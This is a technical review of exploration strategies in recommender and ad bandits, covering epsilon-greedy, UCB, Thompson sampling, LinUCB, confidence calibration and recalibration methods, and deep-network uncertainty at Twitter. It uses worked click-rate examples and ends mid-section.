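# Exploration in recommendation and advertising bandits: how badly calibrated uncertainty leads to biased or harmful outcomes

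## How recommendation and advertising systems explore, and what calibrated uncertainty means

Recommender and advertising systems choose which items (articles, songs, products, ads) to show a person, and they use the responses to adjust later choices. A new item has no record of responses, and the only direct way to learn how people respond to it is to show it to them. Each showing of one item to one person is called an impression. Showing an item partly to learn about it is exploration, while showing the item that current estimates rate best is exploitation. Many systems decide what to explore using a numerical estimate of their own uncertainty. If that estimate is wrong, the system can keep showing poor items for too long or drop good ones after a few unlucky impressions, which harms users, the people who make the items, and advertisers.

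The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that picks one headline to show each reader, who either clicks or doesn't. The reward, which is the algorithm's measure of success, is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. An ad slot works the same way, with the advertiser's payment as the reward. The site never finds out what the same reader would have done with a different headline. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), this missing feedback makes exploration necessary, because always picking the item with the best record would work well if the algorithm saw every item's reward in every round.

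Researchers score a bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Over T rounds,

R(T) = T·P − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T),

where P is the true click rate of the best item and p₁, p₂ and so on are the true click rates of the items that the algorithm showed in each round. A site that shows a 2% headline 1,000 times when it had a 3% headline available has a regret of 10 clicks. In a contextual bandit the algorithm also sees information about the user and the situation, and the comparison is with the best item for that user. Some regret is unavoidable during a cold start, the period in which a system has little or no data on a new item or user.

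### Three rules for choosing what to show

The simplest rule always shows the item with the best estimate so far. Computer scientists call it greedy. Epsilon-greedy adds a fixed dose of chance. With K items and an exploration rate ε, the system does one of two things in each round:

- with probability 1 − ε, it shows the item with the highest estimate;
- with probability ε, it shows an item at random, each with probability 1/K.

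Every trailing item therefore gets the same share of impressions, ε/K, whether it is promising or hopeless. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) calls this exploration "unguided". Che and McInerney (2025) report in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* that production recommenders often use it anyway, because it is easy to run and works with any prediction model. Yan (2022) gives two examples in *Bandits for Recommender Systems*, an overview of industry practice. The publisher Schibsted adds 5% random items to each list that its bandit ranks. Spotify explores only among the 100 items that a separate model rates most relevant, which protects listeners from very poor suggestions but means that every other item has no chance of being explored. Epsilon-greedy uses no estimate of uncertainty, so a bad estimate cannot distort its exploration,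 but it wastes impressions on hopeless items.

An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule directs exploration towards items with little data. The version that Slivkins presents, UCB1, shows each item once and then always picks the item with the highest score,

score = m + √(2 ln T / n),

where m is the item's average reward so far and n is the number of times the system has shown it. An item can score high because people click on it or because the system has hardly tried it. The square root is a confidence radius: for a given item and round, the true rate lies within that distance of the average with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. That guarantee holds for any reward between 0 and 1, and for click rates it is extremely loose. With a horizon of one million rounds, the bonus shrinks to one percentage point only after about 276,000 impressions of a single item. Practitioners accordingly scale the bonus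 with a tuning constant, and a poor choice of constant makes the rule explore far too much or far too little.

Thompson sampling explores by drawing at random. The biostatistician William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for medical trials, and it remained obscure until around 2010, when experiments found that it often matched or beat UCB, as Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, recount. The system keeps a probability distribution over each item's possible click rates, which statisticians call the prior before the data come in and the posterior afterwards. For clicks the usual choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), which has the average α/(α + β) and narrows as α + β grows. Each round then has three steps:

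1. For every item, draw a click rate at random from its Beta(α, β).
2. Show the item with the highest draw.
3. Record the reward r (1 for a click, 0 for none) and update that item alone: α becomes α + r, and β becomes β + 1 − r.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The system has tried two of them 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the 600-success option about 82% of the time, the barely tried option about 18%, and the 400-success option practically never. Each option's share equals the probability, given the data and the prior, that it is the best. Epsilon-greedy would split its random trials equally among the three, although the 400-success option has almost no chance of being the best.

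UCB and Thompson sampling both work only as well as their uncertainty estimates. These estimates are simplest when they come from counting impressions. Yahoo's news algorithm, LinUCB, instead computes its bonus from a linear model of articles and readers, and Twitter's ad bandit drew its uncertainty from a neural network, so in both systems the width of the uncertainty range depends on the model as well as on the amount of data.

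### A worked example with click rates

Suppose an established ad has a click rate of 2%, which long experience has pinned down almost exactly. A new ad arrives whose true rate, unknown to the system, is 1%. The system gives it a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This is a common default: *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019) describes a system that starts every headline there. The new ad's first average estimate is 50%, twenty-five times the rate of the established ad. After n impressions it has 0.01n clicks on average, so its estimate reaches 2% when

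(1 + 0.01n) / (2 + n) = 0.02, which gives n = 96.

The number of impressions needed for an ad's estimated click rate to fall to 2% depends partly on luck. About 62% of such ads get no clicks in their first 48 impressions and reach 2% at that point, while an ad with an early click needs at least 98 impressions. A greedy rule would stop showing the ad soon after its estimate fell below 2%. Thompson sampling keeps showing it longer because some of its sampled click rates are still above 2%. The table compares the uniform prior with Beta(1,99), which has a mean of 1%.

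| Impressions and clicks so far | Average estimate from Beta(1,1) | Chance that a draw exceeds 2% | Average estimate from Beta(1,99) | Chance that a draw exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 impressions | 50% | 98% | 1.0% | 14% |
| 20 impressions, 0 clicks | 4.5% | 65% | 0.8% | 9% |
| 100 impressions, 1 click | 2.0% | 40% | 1.0% | 9% |
| 500 impressions, 5 clicks | 1.2% | 6% | 1.0% | 2% |

Showing one such ad 96 times, at a click rate one percentage point lower, loses only about one click, but a platform that takes in 10,000 of these ads uses nearly a million impressions on them. These figures assume that the system updates after every impression. Che and McInerney point out that real recommenders usually update in batches, for example once a day. If the slot has 10,000 impressions a day, a greedy rule with the uniform prior could give the new ad all of them before the first update and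 lose 100 clicks.

Russo and colleagues recommend fitting a Beta prior for a new ad to the click rates of similar past ads. For example, a Beta(1,100) prior gives less than a 1% chance that the click rate exceeds 5%. They ran 10,000 simulations of three ads whose true click rates were drawn from such distributions, and found that Thompson sampling had higher regret and learned more slowly when it started from a uniform prior. Yan reports that the music service Deezer also got better results with a pessimistic Beta(1,99) prior than with the uniform Beta(1,1), presumably because the pessimistic prior was closer to real response rates.

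The opposite error is to give up on an item too soon. Suppose an item has a true click rate of 3%, clearly better than the established ad. The chance that its first 20 impressions bring no clicks is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so a system that drops items with no clicks after 20 impressions will lose this one more often than not. An ad with a true rate of 1% gets no clicks in 20 impressions 82% of the time, which is only 1.5 times as often, so the result is weak evidence that an ad is bad. Waiting for 100 impressions would cut the risk of dropping the 3% item to about 5%. The early cut-off is overconfident because it treats an average of zero from 20 impressions as the true rate, when a uniform prior updated on the same data still puts the chance of a rate above 3% at slightly more than half.

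A pessimistic prior can do the same damage before there is any data, depending on the selection rule. Under Thompson sampling, a new item that starts at Beta(1,99) beats the established 2% ad in about 14% of draws, so it gets tried. A greedy rule uses only the prior's mean of 1%, which is below the established ad's 2%, so the system never shows the new item.

### The feedback loop

When the system rates an item too highly, it shows the item and the resulting data bring the estimate down, but an item rated too low gets no impressions, so its estimate stays low. This asymmetry drives the feedback loop in which a system learns only from what it shows and so reinforces its earlier choices. *Exploration Trade-offs in Web Recommender Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Delnevo, 2022) describes the effect on markets, where users can click only on what a site offers them, popular items collect more data and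 exposure, and small or niche sellers stay unknown.

Theory confirms that greedy rules can get stuck on an inferior item. In the classic example, the system tries each item once, and by chance the best item gets no click while a worse one does, so the best item never appears again. More initial data lower this risk without removing it. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites earlier proofs that such failures keep a substantial probability even after many initial samples, and even when the choices show modest optimism. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) study problems with finitely many possible reward patterns. They prove that a greedy rule avoids this failure exactly when learning the true rate of any inferior item is enough to prove that the item is inferior. Click rates rarely have this property. Knowing that one ad gets 2%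 does not settle whether another would get 1% or 3%, so while the system shows only the 2% ad, its data remain consistent with a pattern in which that ad is the best. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo call such a false but consistent pattern a decoy, and prove that when one exists, a greedy rule has a positive probability of choosing the inferior item forever, though that probability may be very small.

A system can permanently reject an option even when its uncertainty estimates are good. The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that a decision maker who handles uncertainty perfectly, but values present reward above future reward, will eventually settle on one option permanently, and with positive probability on the wrong one. Qu and colleagues discuss this result under its usual name, incomplete learning. A platform that cares mostly about this quarter's clicks may abandon good items even though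 it knows they might be good.

There is also a serious case for exploring less than long-horizon theory recommends. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a greedy rule that ranks items by (S + a)/(N + b), where S counts clicks, N counts impressions, and a and b are invented clicks and impressions that keep the rule from rejecting an item too soon. (With a = 1 and b = 2, this is the average estimate from the uniform prior above.) They split regret into losses from trying inferior items and losses from committing to the wrong one. Raising the invented counts increases the losses from trying inferior items but makes wrong commitments exponentially rarer. In their numerical experiments, a well-tuned version matched or beat Thompson sampling. Che and McInerney likewise found, in simulations on recommendation data, that well-scheduled random exploration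 can beat a batched form of Thompson sampling over short horizons.

An early rejection matters more the longer the item would have been shown. Showing a 2% ad instead of the 3% item loses 10 clicks over 1,000 remaining impressions and 10,000 clicks over a million. The greedy rule may therefore be right for a headline that is stale by evening, but it is a poor choice for a song or product that could sell for years.

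The evidence that more exploration would raise revenue for whole platforms is weaker. Baeza-Yates and Delnevo argue that it would in the long term, based on simulations with data from a Japanese coupon site and an e-commerce data set. When preferences stayed fixed, their results showed a conflict between earning revenue and estimating click rates accurately. On the coupon data over 5,000 rounds, UCB earned about 159 million yen of the 211 million that an all-knowing system would have made, but its click-rate estimates had a total error of 64%. Thompson sampling had an error of 41% and earned under 12 million yen. The worked example above suggests a possible reason for the low revenue: with 100 coupons per user, 5,000 rounds allow only about 50 impressions each, too few to correct a prior that starts far above the real rates. Their argument for exploration depends on tastes and items continuing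 to change, so that old estimates become inaccurate.

### Two meanings of calibration

In advertising, calibration usually refers to the predicted click rate itself. Under pay-per-click pricing, a platform ranks ads by expected revenue per thousand impressions, which is the predicted click rate times the bid times 1,000. An ad with a bid of $1 and a predicted rate of 2% is valued at $20. If its true rate is 1%, it is worth $10 and may be taking another ad's place. Dai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the most common check, which is to divide the average predicted rate by the observed rate and see whether the result is close to 1. They explain that this check misses errors that cancel out across categories. A model that predicts 3% for travel ads and 1% for book ads, when both actually get 2%, passes if the two groups are equally large, yet it shows travel ads too often and book ads too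 rarely. Their method, *MCNet*, which they tested on data from Huawei's browser ads, therefore penalises uneven errors across categories.

They call their subject "uncertainty calibration", but they correct only a single number per ad. A bandit that explores by uncertainty needs ranges around that number that accurately reflect how far off it may be. *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2024) states the usual criterion, that a 90% range should contain the reward 90% of the time, and likewise for every other level. A system is overconfident if its ranges are too narrow for its actual errors, and underconfident if they are too wide.

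Accurate click predictions do not guarantee calibrated uncertainty. Suppose a long-running ad has a posterior of Beta(200, 9800) for its click rate and a new ad has Beta(1, 49). Both posteriors average exactly 2%, so the predictions for the next impression are identical, and comparing average predictions with average clicks cannot distinguish them. Yet the new ad has a 22% chance of a true rate above 3%, while the long-running ad has practically none. The difference appears only in predictions about several impressions together. For example, the probability of 100 impressions without a click is about 13% for the long-running ad and 33% for the new one. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the same point with coin tosses, and *The Neural Testbed* (2021) reports that methods with similar scores on single predictions differed clearly when tested on ten at a time.

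Statisticians distinguish the randomness of an outcome (aleatoric uncertainty) from the lack of knowledge about its true rate (epistemic uncertainty). Exploration should respond to epistemic uncertainty, because more data reduce only that kind. Correcting predicted probabilities after the fact does not provide an estimate of it. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), such a correction gives a decision maker no way to judge how far the prediction may be from the truth.

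Better measures of this uncertainty are still under development. A standard click model multiplies the chance that a user looks at a position by the chance that the item appeals to them, so a 2% click rate could mean 40% attention and 5% appeal, or 20% attention and 10% appeal. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) write that existing models produce one estimate with no measure of confidence. They instead train a neural network to output a Beta distribution for each item's appeal. In their experiments, the distributions captured uncertainty about unseen items. But Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis also show that their training objective is highest when each distribution shrinks to a single point, which would be total overconfidence. They defend the method as a useful approximation.

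*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares a bandit's 90% ranges with the rewards it later observed, and finds that a wrong assumption about the form of the rewards can make the ranges inaccurate. This check works only for items that the system continues to show. An item dropped after 20 impressions produces no later data, so a live log is least likely to reveal the most damaging overconfident judgements.

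### Clicks, harm and who bears the cost

All of these estimates are of the reward, which is whatever the designer chose to record. Suppose a misleading ad for a diet pill has a click rate of 4%. A bandit with perfectly calibrated uncertainty about clicks will quickly learn this rate and show the ad more. More click data will make its estimate of engagement more certain, but won't reduce the uncertainty about whether buyers were harmed.

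Recording harm as well would help, but harm is often rarer than clicks and takes longer to detect. If an ad leads to an average of one justified complaint per 1,000 impressions, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 1,000. By then, the system already has a usable estimate of the click rate. Russo and colleagues describe a cautious algorithm that chooses only among items whose expected reward exceeds a set minimum. If the reward is clicks, this rule excludes items that people rarely click but still allows the diet pill ad, because people click on it often.

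Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user, while the benefits go mainly to later users. Too little exploration hurts creators and sellers, because a new song that the system rejects early loses its audience, and the system never collects the data that could have reversed the decision. If a platform estimates a new ad's click rate at 1% when it is really 3%, the advertiser must bid three times as much to reach the same rank. If the platform overestimates the click rate of a rival's ad, a better ad can lose the slot.

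Netflix tests new artwork on all its members and describes the burden on each one as very small because the membership is so large. That is a reasonable defence when exploration is spread evenly across members. Regret does not measure how evenly it is spread, because the formula adds up lost reward over rounds without tracking which user each round involved. A total of 10,000 lost clicks could mean one each for 10,000 people or 100 each for 100 people, and it does not show whether those 100 people belong to one group of users.

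## Yahoo's news algorithm LinUCB and the repair of wrong confidence bounds

In 2009 the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page, featured one news article at a time in its main position. Editors chose a small pool of articles and refreshed it every hour, so the system had to estimate the appeal of new articles quickly, often for readers with no history on the site. Lihong Li and three colleagues designed LinUCB (linear upper confidence bound) for this panel and published it in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. Much of the later work on contextual bandits builds on LinUCB, including most of the repairs described below.

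### How LinUCB computes its score

UCB1 only counts how often the system has shown an item. That isn't enough for a personalised site, because 10,000 impressions to sports fans reveal little about how other readers respond to the same article. LinUCB therefore describes each reader by a list of numbers called features, written as a vector x, and assumes that an article's expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

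expected reward = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … = xᵀθ.

The weights θ are unknown, and in the basic version each article has its own. The algorithm scores an article in four steps:

1. Over all past readers who saw the article, add up the matrix A = I + Σ xxᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. A records which kinds of readers have seen the article, and how many of each.
2. Over the same readers, add up b = Σ r x, where r is 1 for a click and 0 for none.
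3. Estimate the weights as θ̂ = A⁻¹b. This is ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus the squared size of the weights. The second part holds the weights close to zero while data are scarce.
4. For the current reader, compute score = xᵀθ̂ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The system then shows the article with the highest score. The square root is the standard deviation of the predicted reward xᵀθ. Ridge regression is equivalent to a Gaussian posterior for θ with mean θ̂ and covariance A⁻¹, so xᵀθ has variance xᵀA⁻¹x. The score adds α of these standard deviations as a bonus for uncertainty.

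Suppose there are only two kinds of readers, sports fans with x = (1, 0) and everyone else with x = (0, 1). If 99 fans and 3 others have seen an article, the matrix A has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. The standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1 for fans and 1/√4 = 0.5 for the others, so the article gets a bonus five times as large when the next reader is not a fan.

With α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), the true expected reward differs from the estimate by at most the bonus, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, α is about 2.36, which gives the estimate for the fans in the example a margin of 24 percentage points either way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this value may be too large in practice and recommend tuning it. The guarantee assumes that rewards are linear in the features and that outcomes are independent once the features are known.

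The matrix A contains the features of past readers but none of their clicks. The exploration bonus therefore shrinks as impressions accumulate, whether the predictions are right or wrong.

### What the Yahoo data showed

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB by replaying a log of Yahoo traffic from May 2009, when the site had shown randomly chosen articles on a random sample of visits. They tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million events from 1 May and compared the algorithms on about 36 million events from 3 to 9 May. They reduced more than 1,000 facts about each reader, such as age group, location and browsing habits, to six numbers: a constant and the reader's closeness to each of five groups with similar tastes. A hybrid version of LinUCB added 36 features whose weights were shared by all articles, so that clicks on one article also informed the estimates for others.

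The researchers imagined a site that splits its traffic into a learning bucket, where the algorithm explores, and a deployment bucket, where every reader gets the article with the highest current estimated click rate. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for randomly chosen articles.

| Algorithm | Deployment, all data | Learning, all data | Deployment, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
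| Epsilon-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 |
| UCB, no features | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy, linear model | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, basic | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 |

In deployment, basic LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than epsilon-greedy without features. Most of that gain came from personalisation, since epsilon-greedy with the same linear model was only 1.5% behind LinUCB. The uncertainty bonus mattered more when data were scarce and in the learning bucket, where LinUCB got 26% more clicks than epsilon-greedy with the linear model.

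These results don't show that LinUCB's ranges were correct. Li and colleagues chose the α that got the most clicks on the tuning day, so it doesn't correspond to any particular level of confidence. The study measured clicks, not how often the ranges contained the true rates. A side result suggests that a bad starting point can persist. The researchers gave a UCB rule initial adjustments for each reader, estimated from September 2008 traffic. The adjustments helped during learning but did not help the rule find the best articles for deployment. The researchers comment that a rule that explores by confidence interval has difficulty correcting such an initial bias.

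### When rewards are not linear

In a hypothetical example, two ads differ only in size, and a model predicts their click rates as θ × size, where θ is a weight shared by both ads. The small ad has size 1 and a true click rate of 3%. The large ad has size 2 and a true click rate of 2%, because it annoys people. Under this model, the large ad always has twice the small ad's estimate and twice its bonus, so LinUCB shows the large ad every time, whatever the value of α.

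After n impressions, A = 1 + 4n and b is about 0.04n, so θ̂ settles at 1%. The prediction for the large ad is 2%, which is correct. For the small ad it is 1%, a third of the true rate. At the 95% setting, the range for the small ad is 1% ± 2.36/√(1 + 4n):

| Impressions of the large ad | Upper end of the range for the small ad | Does the range contain the true 3%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | yes |
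| 10,000 | 2.2% | no |
| 100,000 | 1.4% | no |

The range stops containing the true value after about 3,500 impressions, and the system has still not shown the small ad. It loses 10,000 clicks per million impressions.

A constant feature like the one in Yahoo's model would solve this case, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The problem returns with three sizes, because the medium ad's estimate is the average of the other two, and its bonus is smaller than the average of their bonuses. At least one of the others therefore always outscores it, and LinUCB never shows it, however good it is. Yahoo's basic version gives each article its own weights, which prevents one article from distorting another's estimate. The same error can still occur between readers, for example if an article appeals mainly to the middle-aged and the model represents age as a single number.

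The two-ad example is a variant of one in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017), which also proves a more general result. Any algorithm that achieves the best possible regret when rewards are exactly linear must lose reward at a constant rate on some problem in which just one option departs from the linear model. The proof starts from the fact that such an algorithm tries poor options only about √T times in total over T rounds. If there are about √T poor options, at least one of them gets no more than a few trials. If that option's true reward is then raised until it is the best of all, the algorithm has so little data on it that it may well keep choosing as before and miss it.

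How much this matters depends on the size and shape of the departure. Ghosh and colleagues note that the usual guarantee still holds for small departures, at least when they are small in a suitable technical sense. *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives a regret bound for LinUCB with a term that grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, although this is only an upper limit on the loss and doesn't prove that the loss occurs. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) proves that LinUCB keeps its usual regret on misspecified problems within a certain "robust region". Wrong predictions don't harm the choice as long as the best item still ranks first.

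Ghosh and colleagues propose testing whether a linear model fits before using it. With d features, their algorithm tries d + 1 options k times each, fits the linear model to d of them, and predicts a range for the last. If that range doesn't overlap with the range measured directly, the algorithm discards the features and runs plain UCB. They tried it on a simulation built from Yahoo search-ranking data, with 500 options and 50 features, where the linear model missed the options' average ratings by 0.15 on average (the mean rating was 1.13). With k = 70, the test correctly rejected the linear model, but only after 3,570 rounds of sampling that added to regret. With k = 10, the test wrongly accepted the model, and the algorithm had high regret. The test would also probably miss a single exceptional item in a large catalogue, because that item is unlikely to be in the sample.

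Changes in readers' tastes cause a similar failure. LinUCB adds every impression to its matrix A permanently, so its exploration bonus keeps shrinking even as old clicks go out of date. *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018) analyses 45.8 million visits to the same Yahoo panel over ten days and finds that readers' interests shifted. On this logged data, a version of LinUCB that detects such changes got significantly more clicks than the methods it was compared with.

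### Correcting the ranges with past forecasts

Ali Malik, Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues took a different approach in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the linear model and used its record of errors to correct the ranges. Their version, CalLinUCB, relies on a general recipe called recalibration:

1. For each past forecast, note the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the actual reward fell.
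2. For each level p, compute the share of rewards that fell at or below the stated p-th percentile.
3. Fit a rising curve that converts stated levels into observed ones.
4. Use the curve to correct the limits of new forecasts.

Suppose the reward fell below the stated 95% limit in only 800 of 1,000 forecasts. That limit is in practice an 80% limit. If the reward fell below the stated 99.5% limit in 950 of those forecasts, the system should use the stated 99.5% limit as its 95% limit.

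If the linear model is right, stated and observed levels already agree, the curve is a straight diagonal, and recalibration should change nothing. Malik and colleagues checked this on two synthetic data sets that satisfy the linearity assumption. They then ran tests on four public data sets that may not satisfy it, taken from the UCI repository, a standard collection for testing machine learning. Each test used 2,000 examples, and the table gives average total reward over ten trials.

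| Data set | LinUCB | CalLinUCB | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1209.8 ± 12.1 | 1210.3 ± 12.1 | 1231.8 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1176.3 ± 11.9 | 1174.6 ± 12.0 | 1202.3 |
| Mushroom | 1429.4 ± 154.0 | 1676.1 ± 164.1 | 3122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 ± 3.5 | 677.8 ± 5.0 | 1200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 ± 1.2 | 198.9 ± 4.7 | 1200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 ± 1.7 | 603.7 ± 3.8 | 1200.0 |

Recalibration barely changed the reward on the synthetic data, as expected. The reward nearly tripled on the census data and rose by 21% on Covertype and 51% on Adult. The gain on Mushroom is uncertain because the error margins overlap. Even after recalibration, CalLinUCB earned only 17% of the possible reward on Adult and about half on Covertype, Mushroom and the census data, because better confidence bounds cannot make a linear model fit nonlinear rewards.

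Why recalibration helped is less clear. Malik and colleagues looked at rounds on Covertype in which CalLinUCB chose the best action and LinUCB did not, and found that LinUCB had underestimated the best action and overestimated its own choice. But a pattern like this was almost bound to appear, because they had selected rounds in which LinUCB chose wrongly. Recalibration may simply have been an automatic way of setting α. LinUCB's forecasts are all normal distributions, so if one correction curve serves every action, moving from the 95% to the 99.5% limit just means adding 2.58 standard deviations instead of 1.64. The table doesn't show how much of the gain careful tuning of α by hand would have achieved.

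The recipe is also harder to apply to clicks because each outcome is 0 or 1. No single outcome can fall inside a range of 1.8% to 2.2% for an ad's click rate, even if the range is correct. A platform would have to compare its ranges with click rates over batches of impressions. Malik and colleagues tested CalLinUCB only on benchmarks, so there is no evidence from a live recommender on how well it handles this problem.

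### Later repairs

Ordinary recalibration assumes that future forecasts will go wrong in the same way as past ones. A bandit undermines this assumption because its choices change which data it collects. Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret*, drop the assumption. Their method divides the probability scale into intervals and runs a correcting algorithm in each. These algorithms update after every outcome and partly randomise their answers so that an adversary can't exploit them. They prove that stated probabilities come to match observed frequencies within a chosen tolerance on any sequence of data, even one picked by an adversary, and that the corrected forecasts are at most slightly less accurate than the originals.

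The experiments are more limited than the theorem. In predicting the number of comments on a stream of Facebook posts, the method reduced calibration error from 0.251 to 0.052, slightly lower than the 0.059 reached by a conventional recalibration method. Deshpande and colleagues also used their method to search for the lowest point of standard mathematical test functions, where, unlike in the Facebook task, the algorithm chooses its own data. It found lower points than the uncorrected version. They did not test it on a live recommender.

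Recalibrating in every round requires separate data and extra computation. Bui, Mallada and Liu avoid this step in *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits*. A neural network converts the raw data into features, and a rule like LinUCB uses those features to explore, so rewards need not be linear in the raw data. LinUCB treats all outcomes as equally noisy, whereas this method gives less weight to noisy ones. Its confidence range therefore narrows slowly when rewards are erratic and quickly when they are predictable. For a click with probability p, the noise variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% rate and about 0.02 at a 2% rate. A floor on the variance stops any one observation from counting too much. The system has to estimate p from its own predictions, so a badly wrong prediction also produces a wrong confidence range.

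In tests that again used only benchmarks, the method's regret on one synthetic problem was below 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, about 600 lower than the closest earlier method's. It also had lower regret on UCI data and two image collections, and its confidence ranges were better calibrated on the synthetic data.

*Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cold start. After each round, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) predicts the rewards of the articles that were not shown, and LinUCB adds these predictions to its data as if they were fractions of real impressions. This can harm calibration, because each prediction enlarges A and so narrows the range for an article even if no reader has seen it. The researchers therefore give the predictions less weight when the language model's recent errors on displayed articles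 are large.

In a test on Microsoft news data, this safeguard did not help. Regret after 100 rounds was 32 without the language model, 26 with a constant weight of 0.1, and 33 with the error-based weight. Pershin and colleagues conclude that their rule reduced the weight too much. Their figures don't support this explanation, because for the errors they report, between 0.05 and 0.08, the formula gives weights of 0.13 to 0.18, which are higher than the 0.1 that did better. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences may be due to chance.

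Their error measure was also a weak test of skill. About 38% of rounds included an article that the reader had clicked, and each round had five articles, so the click rate was about 7.6% per article. Always predicting 7.6% would give an average squared error of about 0.07, which is within the range of the language model's errors.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for some

These corrections pool outcomes from many users and items. Deshpande and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee is an average over all rounds. Suppose 90% of a site's users belong to a majority for whom the stated 90% ranges contain the truth 95% of the time, and for the remaining 10% of users they contain it only 45% of the time. The overall figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the system passes the check. If the errors for the smaller group are mostly underestimates, the system will abandon items that those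 users would have liked. (A later section covers LinUCB's effect on minority users.)

Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that predictions be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a multicalibration method that Meta runs in production. Engineers list the features that matter, such as age and country, but don't define the groups. The method then trains decision trees to find combinations of features and predicted values where the original model is miscalibrated, corrects the predictions there, and repeats until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

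Hundreds of Meta's models use MCGrad. For 24 of 27 models in live A/B tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that applies one curve to all predictions. This supports the view that errors within groups are common and worth correcting. But MCGrad corrects predicted probabilities, not the ranges that guide exploration, so these tests don't show that a bandit would explore better with it.

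Miscalibration is also hard to detect in small groups. Suppose the model predicts a 2% click rate for a group with 200 impressions, and the true rate is 3%. That prediction implies 4 clicks, and the group produces 6 on average, a gap no larger than the usual random variation. Tax and colleagues prevent their trees from isolating groups with too little data, because corrections based on so few outcomes would often make the predictions worse.

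Recalibration cannot correct the estimates for items that the system never shows, because there are no outcomes to compare them with. In the example of the two ads, the system can check only its forecasts for the large ad, and those are right. Recalibration would therefore find no error, and the estimate for the small ad would stay at a third of its true rate. Some random exploration would expose the mistake. If the system picked an ad at random in 1% of 100,000 impressions, the small ad would get about 500 of those 1,000 random impressions and about 15 clicks, where the model predicts 5. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, though, 1,000 random impressions would reach fewer than one item in ten.

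## Uncertainty from deep networks at Twitter and Google

LinUCB can compute the uncertainty of its predictions because they are weighted sums of fixed features. Most large platforms now rank items with deep neural networks instead. A network passes the features of a user and an item through several layers of learned weights and outputs a single score, such as a predicted click rate of 2%. Training adjusts the weights so that the scores fit past clicks, and the system keeps only the final weights.

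The score doesn't show how much data it is based on. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes the score as a belief that puts all its probability on one value, so the system always treats its estimate for every item as certain.

In principle a system could keep a probability distribution over all the network's weights, as ridge regression does for LinUCB, but the matrix required would be too large. LinUCB inverts a matrix with one row per feature, and the equivalent for a network has one row per weight. *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2023) puts the memory for such a matrix at 7.45 terabytes for a network with about a million weights and 745 terabytes for ten million. Twitter and Google therefore used approximations. Twitter made many slightly different predictions for each ad and measured their spread, while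 Google treated only the last layer of its network as uncertain.

### Heads and dropout in Twitter's ads

Twitter's display ad system predicted each ad's click rate and served the ads with the highest predictions. It retrained continuously on the results, which created a feedback loop. *Deep Bayesian Bandits* (Guo, Ktena and colleagues, 2020) tested several ways of adding exploration.

One method was bootstrapping, which trains several copies of the network on different subsets of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar for familiar ads and different for unfamiliar ones, and the spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. Ten copies need roughly ten times the computing of one. A version that needs less computing shares the lower layers and splits only at the top into several output branches, called heads. Training all the heads on the same data reduces the computing further, and the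 heads then differ only because they start from different random weights.

Another was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Engineers usually apply it during training to prevent overfitting. If they leave it on during prediction, every pass through the network gives a slightly different click rate. Guo and colleagues put dropout in a single small layer near the output and called the result a hybrid because the random subsets of units act like heads. The system runs the computationally heavy lower layers once per ad and repeats only the last step.

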